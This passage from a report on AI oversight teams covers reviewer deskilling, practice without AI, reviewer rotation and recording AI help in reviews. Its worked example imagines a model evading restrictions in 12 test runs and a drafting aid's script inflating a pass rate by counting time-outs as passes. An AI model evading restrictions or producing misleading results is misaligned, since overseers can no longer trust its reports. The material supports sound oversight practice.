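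| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment shows AI access lowered the average score, but the comparison between ways of using AI is only descriptive. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what anyone remembered months later. Anthropic expects AI agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant, to have a larger effect on learning.

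Other experiments disagree about whether AI harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them:

- Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, and their later unaided test scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.
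- Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI improved performance at the time but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions and not hints.
- In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, those who had ChatGPT's help wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned.

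People seem to learn more when they ask an AI to explain than when they ask it for the answer. This pattern recurs across the experiments, but in each one the participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. A team has good reason to encourage people to ask for explanations rather than answers, but it should not assume that this habit alone will produce competent reviewers.

Someone who has lost a skill can refresh it through practice, but someone who never learned it needs to be taught first.

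### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airlines have worried about fading skills for decades. In 2009 an Air France flight stalled and crashed into the Atlantic after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause.

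*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined which skills suffer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much help the pilots got. Sometimes the autopilot flew, and at other times the pilots flew by hand, with either the computer's guidance or only the raw instrument readings.

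The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, according to Werfelman (2015) in *Use It or Lose It*. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues concluded that this ability may depend on how actively pilots stay engaged while the automation is flying. The experiment was small and compared levels of automation at one stage of the pilots' careers, so it did not track how any skill decayed over time.

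Oversight teams should prioritise practising diagnosis and judgement over routine execution. Running a test script or formatting a table is like handling the controls, and a person can probably pick it up again quickly. Working out why a run timed out, or noticing that a pass rate doesn't fit the logs, is closer to what the pilots found hard. The analogy has limits, because finding polyps looks more like scanning instruments than navigating, yet polyp detection still seemed to decline in Poland.

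Casner's point about engagement also suggests that reviewers can keep some of their skill during AI-assisted work, for example by predicting what an AI summary of a transcript will report before they open it.

#### The FAA's guidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged manual flying for more than a decade. Its *SAFO 17007* (2017), a safety alert to airlines, lists training topics that include managing an aircraft's energy and how aircraft perform at high and low altitude. Pilots need to understand these topics as well as rehearse the movements. In the alert, the FAA also encourages policies for manual flying on ordinary flights, with crews assessing the risks to decide when conditions are suitable (Werfelman, 2017).

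The FAA's draft circular on flightpath management (2022) covers manual flying, monitoring, and the management of automated systems. US rules require airlines to train pilots in these topics. The circular only encourages extra manual flying on regular flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

Evidence that the guidance works is hard to find. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* was designed to ask 324 respondents what their companies had done in response to the 2017 alert. Even a full set of answers would show only whether airlines had changed their training, not whether their pilots had become better at handling a failure. The guidance is therefore based on accidents, experiments like Casner's and a plausible argument. An oversight team can reasonably act on the same kind of argument, provided it measures the results.

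### A practice programme for the oversight team

No study establishes how much practice without AI a reviewer needs. The programme below is a starting point for the team that reviews the safety report.

| Task without AI | How often | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Read and label 20 raw transcripts, including some that timed out | Two hours every two weeks | Two people label the same transcripts and settle their disagreements from the logs. |
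| Work out why an old analysis script produced a wrong number | Three hours a month | The organiser reveals the known cause and explains how the original reviewers missed it. |
| Design an evaluation for one claim, such as that the new model respects its restrictions | One day a quarter | A colleague looks for ways a model could pass the test and still evade the restrictions. |
| Write the main argument of a safety report in two pages, from the evidence alone | Half a day a quarter | A colleague who knows the evidence questions the writer, who then compares the argument with the report the team issued. |

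This takes about 34 hours a quarter, or 7% of a full-time job. The team should practise a task more often if reviewers start to miss more planted errors in it, and less often if their results stay steady. After several months away, a reviewer should do one session of each kind before taking on an AI-off critique.

Feedback matters at least as much as frequent practice. The Polish doctors may have got worse despite doing hundreds of unaided examinations. Each task in the table, by contrast, ends with the reviewer finding out what they missed. Old reports are useful for this because the team already knows what was wrong with them.

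Longer sessions could follow the format in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), which describes three-hour training sessions for people who review AI projects. Each session has 30 minutes of theory, a 90-minute exercise in groups of up to seven, and 45 to 60 minutes for the groups to compare answers. The exercises are not about working without AI, but the comparison at the end would suit a team that wants reviewers to explain their reasoning. Each person should write down an answer before the group talks, because otherwise quieter members can depend on their colleagues much as they might depend on an AI.

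Practice should include more than exercises. The FAA encourages pilots to fly manually on ordinary flights, and a team could likewise review some live work without AI, choosing pieces in which a mistake would be easy to correct, such as a small update to an existing test. The main conclusion of the safety report is unsuitable unless the reviewer is also the right person to critique it.

Reviewers will be tempted to use AI during practice that is meant to be AI-free. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. Reviewers have less reason to cheat if their practice results don't affect pay or promotion, and if managers set aside time for practice instead of adding it to a full week.

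#### What juniors should do first

Newcomers should do each kind of task unaided before they use the drafting aid for it. For the safety report, that could mean:

- labelling 100 raw transcripts and going through the labels with a senior reviewer
- tracing one published pass rate back through the script to the individual runs
- finding and fixing a known fault in an analysis script
- writing a short argument against deployment as well as one in favour.

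Reviewers are ready to move on when they can explain their result to a colleague and say what evidence would change it. This is a better test than the number of transcripts they have read. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly recommends that trainee surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and have it assessed periodically.

After this stage, juniors could ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar error or piece of code, but would still write the solution themselves. Contractor and Reyes's result is a reason not to ban AI for longer than necessary, because a good explanation may help people learn. Last, juniors would get full use of the drafting aid and join the regular practice that everyone else does.

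Learning this way takes longer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, four of the 26 programmers without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. A manager who judges juniors by how quickly they produce work will push them towards the habits associated with the lowest quiz scores.

### AI-free days at work

Some employers have begun to worry about their staff's dependence on AI, but there is more advice than policy. In *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников* ("They fear for the development of young employees"), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Lubnina reports that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend "days without AI", which they compare to school tests without a calculator. Lubnina does not name a company that has adopted the practice.

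The same article reports that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles, and that its managers have been on retreats without phones or laptops. Neither the exercises nor the retreats would give a reviewer practice in reading logs or questioning a pass rate.

An AI-free day has a similar weakness, because a reviewer can spend it in meetings. It would help an oversight team only if they used it for particular tasks with feedback. Lubnina also describes a "10-80-10" rule from the entrepreneur Ryan Deiss, in which people think a little first, let AI do most of the work and evaluate the result at the end. This gives AI the middle of the job, where the unaided programmers met the errors that seem to have taught them to debug.

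### Will people adapt, and do all skills matter?

A formal programme would be unnecessary if people learned to use AI without losing their abilities, and some evidence suggests this is possible. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss, and some of Shen and Tamkin's participants learned well with AI. The AI group also rated its own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, so people may partly notice when AI reduces their learning.

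But noticing is not enough when people are in a hurry. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's study knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers had told them to finish as fast as they could. Of the 24 people in the AI group whose way of working was classified, half used the assistant in ways associated with quiz scores below 40%. An analyst with a deadline and no quiz afterwards has even less reason to stop and learn.

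The other objection, that some skills aren't worth keeping, is partly right. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a person can easily correct a syntax error with AI or a web search. An oversight team can let a skill lapse if mistakes will be obvious without it, or if someone could relearn it before it was needed. Writing code for charts usually meets this test. Reading raw transcripts doesn't, because a reviewer who can't do it can't tell when an AI summary is wrong.

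An expert reaction to the Polish study, published by the Science Media Centre (2025), describes two views on whether lost skill matters in medicine. Some people would ask "who cares" if doctors with AI find more cancer, while others would reply that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The first argument was weak in the Polish clinics, because doctors there did not find more adenomas with AI than they had before it was introduced. An oversight team has a further reason to keep its skills. Its job is to find out whether an AI can be trusted, so it cannot assume that the AI is trustworthy when deciding which skills to give up.

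## Rotating people and tools

A reviewer who can still read raw logs may miss a timed-out run at the end of a long session, or give the benefit of the doubt to developers they have worked with for years. Organisations rotate people to prevent such lapses. But rotation can mean four things, and evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do.

| What changes | Problem it addresses | Main evidence | How far it applies to an oversight team |
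|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on shift | Fatigue | Laboratory studies of sustained attention | Directly to live monitoring and long transcript sessions, weakly to reading a report |
| Who reviews which project | Attachment to a system or its makers | Audit partners and nuclear inspectors | By analogy only |
| Which evaluation aid the team uses | Habituation to one tool's blind spots | Studies of correlated errors between models | Supports using different tools, but not switching on a schedule |
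| Who works without AI | Dependence on AI | Studies of skill loss and of wrong AI advice | Supports some unaided work, but no particular schedule |

### Taking turns at monitoring

In the Second World War, radar and sonar operators could get worse at spotting enemy craft during a half-hour watch. Experiments on the problem date from 1948. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes the effect as a growing failure to detect targets as a task goes on. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work.

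Breaks from the task reduce the decline, according to *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*, though how best to structure them is still unclear. In one early experiment, people's responses slowed over a session of 40 to 50 minutes, and an interruption after 40 minutes brought an improvement.

The decline does not always appear. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports an experiment in which people had to hold back their response to an occasional signal. In the demanding version, they succeeded 59% of the time in the first block of trials and 50% in the fourth. In the easier version, the success rate stayed at about 65% throughout. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that a decline may be clearer in a group's average than in any one person. A team should therefore measure how long its own reviewers last on its own transcripts.

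Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that people may detect fewer targets because they have become less able to recognise them or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by flagging 80% of transcripts in which the new model tried to evade a restriction, and 20% of harmless ones. If the rates later change to 60% and 20%, the reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart. If they change to 60% and 8%, the reviewer can tell them apart about as well as before but has become more reluctant to flag anything. A break may restore lost attention, while a reluctant reviewer may need a clearer rule about what to flag.

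These findings apply most directly to someone who watches an AI agent's actions live, because the agent sets the pace and the watcher can't go back to a missed event. They also apply to a reviewer who labels 60 transcripts in an afternoon. Half-hour blocks with a change of task in between are a sensible start. Transcript order matters too, because a log sorted from shortest to longest puts the timed-out runs last, when the reviewer is most tired. The laboratory results apply much less to someone reading the finished safety report, who can stop, go back and check.

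### When auditors change clients

Many countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand the client to a colleague after a set number of years. Opponents say the new partner lacks knowledge of the client. Supporters expect the new partner to take a fresh look, and partners to take more care when a colleague will soon inherit their files.

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang tested these claims with Chinese data on audit adjustments, the changes auditors make to a client's figures. Auditors made adjustments significantly more often in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. This pattern is consistent with both effects that supporters of rotation predict.

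*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two, especially at larger clients. New partners at the four biggest audit firms seemed to struggle for the first year, and those at other firms for at least the first three.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz) studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, it found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a fresh look helped. As an exception, CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that companies announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the first two years after a rotation. New partners may have uncovered their predecessors' mistakes, which would count in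 favour of rotation, but the timing alone cannot show that.

The three studies used different measures, so they can all be right. More adjustments during an audit do not guarantee better final accounts. Preparation may also explain part of the difference. Gipper and colleagues found that US audit firms used "shadowing" before a change of lead partner, and that audit hours rose after a mandatory rotation. Their earlier working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that early rotations and changes of audit firm were more disruptive than mandatory rotations. However, a successor who learns about the client by shadowing the outgoing partner may also come to see it the same way.

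The audit research is only an analogy for oversight teams, because audited accounts follow established standards, while a safety report may rest on new tests. The research still gives a reason to fix handover dates well in advance. It also suggests an easier measure that requires no handover. If reviewers know that a colleague will re-examine a random sample of their files, they may take the same extra care as an audit partner about to hand over.

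### Inspectors who live beside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They work beside the people they inspect and usually live nearby, so their position is closer to that of an oversight team inside an AI developer. NRC (2022) guidance discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell managers about any existing relationships with staff or contractors.

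The NRC has also limited how long an inspector can stay at one site, but has changed the limit repeatedly. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the early history.

| Period | Maximum stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| From the early years of the programme, which began in 1978 | 3 years | To protect inspectors' objectivity |
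| From 1981 | 5 years | High turnover, partly because moving house was so expensive |
| From 1984 | No fixed limit | Congress's auditors warned that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| From 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and a wider pool of experienced staff |
| From the late 1990s | 7 years | Savings on relocation |
| From 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

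Those auditors, from the General Accounting Office, noted that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant. An inspector who takes ℓ years to learn a plant and stays for T years is fully proficient for (T − ℓ)/T of the tour. If learning takes two years, that is a third of a three-year tour, 60% of a five-year tour and 80% of a ten-year tour. High turnover makes the loss worse. In November 1997, inspectors below senior rank had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, so many were probably still learning the plant.

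The NRC's evidence on objectivity is much weaker than its evidence on staffing. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but based this on experience and gave no measurements. NRC's *Benchmarking* compared the NRC with five other US agencies and found that none of them was concerned about its employees' objectivity. The agency most like the NRC dropped its tour limits in 2022. However, an agency may be unconcerned about objectivity because it has not looked for a problem.

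*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) supported the ten-year limit on tours because having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) recorded that the Commission approved the limit for the same reason. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), NRC staff had concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer tours.

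Such safeguards take staff time, which can run out. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that the NRC got its lowest rating that year on its measure of inspector objectivity through diverse experience. Aird attributes the rating to the government shutdown and expects it to recover. A software company under deadline pressure could easily cancel the same kind of safeguard.

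The NRC's main reason for longer tours does not apply to an AI developer, where a reviewer can change projects without moving house, but the time it takes to learn a system still matters. If a reviewer needs three months to understand a product team's test software, they are fully proficient for 75% of a one-year term and 88% of a two-year term. Two years is a reasonable first guess for a maximum. The limit should apply to time with the same product team, because a new model name every few months does not change which people the reviewer spends time with.

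### Changing the evaluation aid

A reviewer who uses one evaluation tool for a year learns what it usually reports and may stop looking for anything else. Models share only some of their errors, so a different tool may catch what the first one misses.

Switching tools helps most with faults that recur. Suppose the team reuses the analysis script from the safety report every month, and the team's current aid always misses the rule about timed-out runs, while another aid always detects it. Without rotation, the fault could remain indefinitely. If the team switches aids every three months, the fault lasts three months at most. But a fault that appears in only one report has an even chance of being checked with the aid that misses it. For a claim that could change the decision to deploy, the team should run both aids on the same evidence.

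A new tool also makes results hard to compare over time. If the number of reported faults doubles after a switch, the reports may have become worse, or the new tool may raise more false alarms. Running both tools on a few of the same reports would distinguish between these explanations. The team should also test the new tool on old reports with known faults before relying on it, because a scheduled replacement may be worse than the old tool.

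### A four-week rota

Reviewers can alternate between work with AI and work without it. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that alternating may not be enough to preserve skill, but a rota also guarantees that someone is free to review each report without AI. The figures below are illustrative.

Eight reviewers form four pairs, and each pair works without AI one week in four. The team receives two reports a week, each with 11 claims to check. A reviewer can check three claims a week with AI, or two without it if unaided review takes 1.5 times as long.

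The six reviewers with AI therefore check 18 claims, and the two without AI check four. Each report gets one reviewer without AI, who checks the report's two most important claims. In the safety report, these are the pass rate and the conclusion that the new model respected its restrictions. The team checks 22 claims a week, about 8% fewer than the 24 it would check if everyone used AI.

In general, if m of N reviewers work without AI and unaided review takes t times as long, throughput falls by:

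(m/N)·(1 − 1/t)

The loss is this small only because the AI-off reviewer is limited to two claims. If every report needed one complete review without AI and another with it, about five of the eight reviewers would have to work without AI at t = 1.5, and throughput would fall by (t − 1)/(t + 1), or 20%.

| Time ratio t | Fall in throughput, two of eight without AI | Claims those two can check per week | Fall if every report gets two complete reviews, one without AI |
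|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5% | 4.8 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 17% | 2 | 50% |

The pair's checks of important claims fall by more than the losses in the first column, which look mild even at high ratios. Two reports a week contain four important claims, of which the pair can check only three at t = 2 and two at t = 3. The team would then have to move a third reviewer off AI or accept fewer reports. Before it sets the rota, it should time a few real reviews with and without AI, separately for transcripts and scripts, since the ratio probably differs between them.

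A fixed rota can also assign an important claim to the wrong person. Pairing a reviewer who is good with transcripts and one who is good with scripts makes this less likely, and reviewers should be able to swap weeks when neither person in the pair suits the report. Nobody should start an AI-off week on a report if they read its AI summaries the week before.

### Handovers and scarce specialists

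Every change of reviewer risks losing knowledge that nobody wrote down. The outgoing reviewer may know that the test software records some time-outs as normal exits, while the newcomer would trust the exit codes. A handover note would help, but if the outgoing reviewer has an AI draft it from old reports, the newcomer's first impression of the project comes from the AI. The newcomer should look through a sample of raw logs and write down questions before reading the note.

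Overlapping terms give the outgoing and incoming reviewers time to compare what they see. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a goal of about three months of overlap for inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants, but allows for sudden departures that can make this impossible. An oversight team could manage with a few weeks, in which both reviewers label the same transcripts separately and then discuss the differences. This should reveal unwritten knowledge without simply passing on the outgoing reviewer's opinions.

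A small team could copy other parts of the fuel plant rules. Inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site, a promotion does not restart the ten-year clock, and inspectors should not normally return to a plant they have left. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* supports the rule on returning, finding that partners who went back to former clients tended to treat them more favourably. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if they had faced larger adjustments just before that partner became eligible to return. A product team that has just had a strict review should therefore have no say in who reviews it next.

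Some teams have too few specialists to rotate. If only one person can follow the analysis scripts, moving them to another project leaves nobody who can interpret the pass rate. The NRC had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it had so many vacancies that it placed some trainees in inspector posts before they had finished qualifying. A team should train a successor before setting a date for the move.

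Until then, it can keep the specialist in place and rotate only the second reviewer, who checks the specialist's findings against the evidence. This preserves knowledge of the system and brings in someone with no history on the project. The Chinese audit results do not directly support this arrangement, because Zhang, quoted by CUHK Business School, says the same rotation rules normally apply to lead and review partners in China. The arrangement works only if the second reviewer understands the script well enough to disagree with the specialist. If nobody in the team does, the company could borrow an engineer from elsewhere for the two or three days it takes to check the pass rate, and send its own specialist to another team for a week in return.

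## Recording who reasoned and with what help

An engineer from another team who checks the pass rate needs to know how the first reviewers reached their view of it. An approval log is little help. It might show that a reviewer approved version 3 of the safety report at 16:20 on Tuesday and a manager approved it on Wednesday, but the reviewer's entry would look the same whether they had read 60 transcripts or only glanced at the evaluation aid's comments.

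A reasoning record must show who first formed each judgement, what that person had seen by then, which model and version helped with each part of the work, and what changed afterwards and why. The engineer can then tell whether two reviewers who agreed had each read the logs or had both read the same AI summary. If the team later learns that one version of the drafting aid tends to count time-outs as passes, they can find every report in which that version wrote the script.

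### A template and a worked entry

The team should keep a separate record for each claim that could change the decision to deploy, because a reviewer may reach one conclusion unaided and take another from an AI. The entry below covers the disputed pass rate, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Entry | How the team captures it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new model passed 96% of its 4,000 test runs (report, version 3). | Automatically |
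| Origin of the claim | The drafting aid (model and exact version, session 118) wrote the script and the sentence. An analyst accepted both on 2 March without opening the logs. | Automatically for the model, session and date; the analyst adds the rest |
| First human judgement | Reviewer A, locked 9 March, 15:40: the script counts timed-out runs as passes. Do not deploy until the team has recounted. 95% confident that the true rate is lower, 60% that the difference matters. | The reviewer writes it; the system adds the time |
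| Seen by then | Test criteria, script, run logs, report and 60 transcripts, three of them from timed-out runs. No AI summaries or comments. | Automatically for files; the reviewer adds meetings and conversations |
| AI help by then | None. | The reviewer declares it, after working on a computer without AI tools |
| Later AI critique | Evaluation aid (model and exact version, session 131), 10 March, 09:10: a server fault caused the time-outs. The aid had not seen the reviewer's judgement. | Automatically |
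| Evidence checked next | The server log shows that the fault explains 170 of the 200 time-outs. In 12 of the other 30 runs, the new model was trying to get round a restriction. | The reviewer, with links to the log entries |
| Revised judgement | 10 March, 16:30: the pass rate is about 95%, and that error alone would not stop deployment. The report is wrong that the new model respected its restrictions. Do not deploy. | The reviewer writes it; the system adds the time |
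| Reason for the change | The server log, which the reviewer opened because of the AI's comment. The reviewer found the 12 runs without AI. | The reviewer |
| Not checked | Runs that finished normally, apart from the 57 in the sample. | The reviewer |
| Decision | The team lead put deployment on hold on 11 March until the team has investigated the 12 runs. | The team lead |

The revised pass rate leaves out the 170 runs that the server fault interrupted and counts the other 30 time-outs as failures, which gives 3,640 passes in 3,830 runs.

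If the reviewer had accepted the AI's comment without checking it, the reason for the change would have cited only that comment, and a later reader would know to open the server log.

### What existing practices capture

Programmers, journals and makers of writing software already record AI help, but none of the four practices below covers everything in the template.

| Practice | Captured automatically | Self-reported | Missed |
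|---|---|---|---|
| The Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted patches, now withdrawn | Nothing about AI use | That AI helped and, at first, which model | What the AI did, and whether the person understood the result |
| Lines that coding agents add to commits (saved changes to code) | The agent's name, sometimes the model and a link to the session | Any wording the user substitutes | Help from other tools, and everything after the user switches the lines off |
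| Journals' disclosure statements | Usually nothing | The tool and what the author used it for | Whether the author or the AI reached a view first, and any use the author forgot or hid |
| Writing tools that log a document's history | The time and account behind each edit and, in some tools, whether someone typed or pasted the text | Usually nothing | Where an idea came from, and AI text that someone retyped |

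Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued in public about their rule for recording AI help. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* originally told contributors to mark each AI-assisted patch (a proposed change to the code) with an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. In the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. Developers could find the affected code if a copyright ruling went against the model, or if the model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would prove valuable.

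Brauner (2026) proposed in the same thread to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names advertised companies' products and added little information. A later version of the Linux kernel documentation adopted the short form. Another kernel developer, Theodore Ts'o, supported making the model name optional because some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public. Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes him in a second thread, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*.

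The short tag was easier to comply with, but nobody could use it to trace the work of a faulty model. An oversight team inside an AI developer may well use unreleased models too. It can name these models because its records stay within the company. It should also record the exact version, in case a model changes but keeps the same name.

Neither form of the tag showed what the AI had done. Burkov (2026), in the second thread, listed seven levels of help, from having a model write a whole patch in one go to learning something from the AI overview above Google search results. He used the tag when a model had written the code, even if he had checked every line. He left it out when a model had helped him explore designs, find a bug or review his own patch, because otherwise almost every patch would carry it.

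An oversight team would have to distinguish help with reasoning from help with wording. A reviewer who writes every word of a critique but got the main objection from an AI has lost more independence than one who had an AI tidy the sentences. The record should therefore state which task the AI did and in which session.

The session matters because one tool can both draft and review. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said in October 2026 that the coding assistant Claude Code had, under his direction, produced the code, tests, review and first draft of the text for one set of patches. A reader of the short tag would not have known that the same assistant wrote and reviewed the code.

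The current Linux kernel documentation advises AI assistants to fix a bug in the session where they found it, because the model can still use its earlier reasoning. That may produce better fixes, but reusing the session is wrong for an independent review. Without session numbers, nobody could tell afterwards whether the team had reused a session.

#### Lines that coding agents add themselves

Some coding agents label their own work, so nobody has to remember to do it. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's command-line coding agent by default adds a line naming Codex as co-author, without a model version. Users can replace the line with their own text or remove it by leaving the setting empty. The guide also suggests putting the session number in the name of the code branch, so that a programmer who later finds a fault knows where to start looking.

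The default line that Anthropic's Claude Code adds to commits includes the model's name and version, according to a copy of the settings published by brewpirate. The developer site VelvetShark says that Claude Code also adds a link to the session when someone works in the cloud or by remote control, and explains how to switch off both. An oversight team should not leave these settings to individuals. The link is the most useful part because it lets a later reader see what the analyst asked and what the AI answered. But if an analyst asks a chatbot in a browser why a run timed out and types the answer into the script, the commit won't show that an AI helped.

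#### Telling the reviewer or keeping a history

Disclosure can help someone decide how to review a piece of work now or trace a fault in it years later. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said in the second thread that he cared only about its use in review. Kernel maintainers have since suggested that contributors describe AI help in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leave it out of the permanent history of the code. According to a reply in the first thread, the Kubernetes project, which makes software for running applications across many computers, similarly requires disclosure but forbids "assisted-by" lines in commits.

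LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up in the kernel, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. Cover letters may survive in mailing-list archives, but a programmer would have to search for the right one. In a safety report, the details of AI help should stay attached to the claim for as long as anyone relies on it.

### When people do not report AI use

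In July 2026 Corbet counted 706 commits tagged as AI-assisted in an early version of one kernel release, about 5% of the total. By October the share in the next release was about 10% (1,884 of 18,533 changes), according to LinuxStans. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. If the same share of patches had AI help, an untagged patch had an 89% chance of being AI-assisted, so a maintainer could learn almost nothing from a missing tag.

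LinuxStans reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash against people who use AI. When Corbet circulated Brauner's patch, he noted that at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting code. Some ICML reviewers, who faced a ban instead of a disclosure rule, also used AI without admitting it at the time.

The developers disagreed about what followed from this. Vlastimil Babka argued that nobody can prove undisclosed use, so the rule penalises only people who are honest. Pinchart (2026) replied in the first thread that contributors who hide AI use are penalised too, because maintainers will trust them less. He later added that people learn from a policy what the project expects, even if some of them cheat. But the kernel's maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the tag, and the request for it no longer appears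 in the current documentation. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then and supported the removal.

Torvalds defended the decision by saying, "I expect people to understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use. That is a reasonable standard for code, which other people can test without knowing who wrote it, but it is not enough for an oversight team. A reviewer can understand an AI's argument that the time-outs are harmless without forming their own view, and the team would then be counting the AI's opinion twice. Torvalds is right, though, that a label doesn't show whether someone understands their work, and a team needs some way to check that they do.

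Babka's objection applies to any team in which admitting AI use makes life harder. If a reviewer writes that an AI suggested the main objection, the team should arrange and allow time for a second reading of the claim, and not hold the admission against the reviewer. During the kernel debate, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another developer said he would find it useful. The template does something similar by requiring reviewers who had no AI help to write "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody filled in the field.

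Honest people also misremember where ideas came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people were worse at remembering an idea's source when AI was involved, especially when a person and an AI had each contributed part of the work. The odds of identifying the source correctly were 95% lower when the AI had the idea and the person developed it, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the AI developed it. For someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, these reductions would lower accuracy to about 31% and 56% respectively.

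When an analyst uses a drafting aid, the work mixes the analyst's reasoning with the aid's suggestions. If the team waits until the end of the project to ask whether the decision to count a timed-out run as a pass first came from the analyst or the aid, the analyst may sincerely give the wrong answer. People should fill in their part of the record on the day they do the work.

### What a log cannot prove

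The company's own AI tools can automatically save the model version, the session and the text of each exchange, much as the reviewing website does in the NeurIPS experiment, so the record doesn't depend on reviewers remembering to fill in a form. These tools can't record AI use on a reviewer's personal phone. The lock at 15:40 proves that the critique existed before the evaluation aid produced its own, but the reviewer could have copied it from another chatbot at 15:35. File logs have a similar weakness, because a transcript may have been open for six minutes without anyone reading it.

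A team should not rely on AI-text detectors to close this gap. Suppose reviewers write 200 critiques a year and 20 contain AI-written text. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 16 correctly and about four by mistake, so about one accusation in five would be false. As with the ICML reviews, a detector would also miss a reviewer who took the objection from an AI but wrote the text themselves, and it might flag one who only had an AI correct the grammar.

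A better check is to ask the reviewer to defend the judgement in person, without AI. The interviewer should come from outside the reviewer's line of management and should have read the record. The reviewer can consult the raw logs but not the written critique. For the pass rate, 20 minutes would be enough to ask:

- which run first made the reviewer doubt the figure
- why the server fault does not explain all the time-outs
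- what evidence would have led the reviewer to accept the report
- whether a transcript that the reviewer has not seen before should count as a pass.

The question about the unseen transcript is the hardest to prepare for with an AI's help. The interview should happen within about a week, before an honest reviewer forgets the details. Interviewers need to allow for people who reason well on paper but badly aloud. A reviewer who studies an AI's argument closely enough could still answer every question, so the interview is better evidence of understanding than of independence. If the answers are poor, someone else should review the claim.

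The team can't interview every reviewer about every record. If it picks 10% of records at random, a reviewer who has passed off an AI's view as their own in 20 records has an 88% chance of being interviewed about at least one of them. Someone who does it once has a 10% chance. Random interviews can expose a habit but will usually miss a single lapse, so the team should always interview the reviewer behind a claim that could change the decision to deploy.

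### Keeping the record from becoming surveillance

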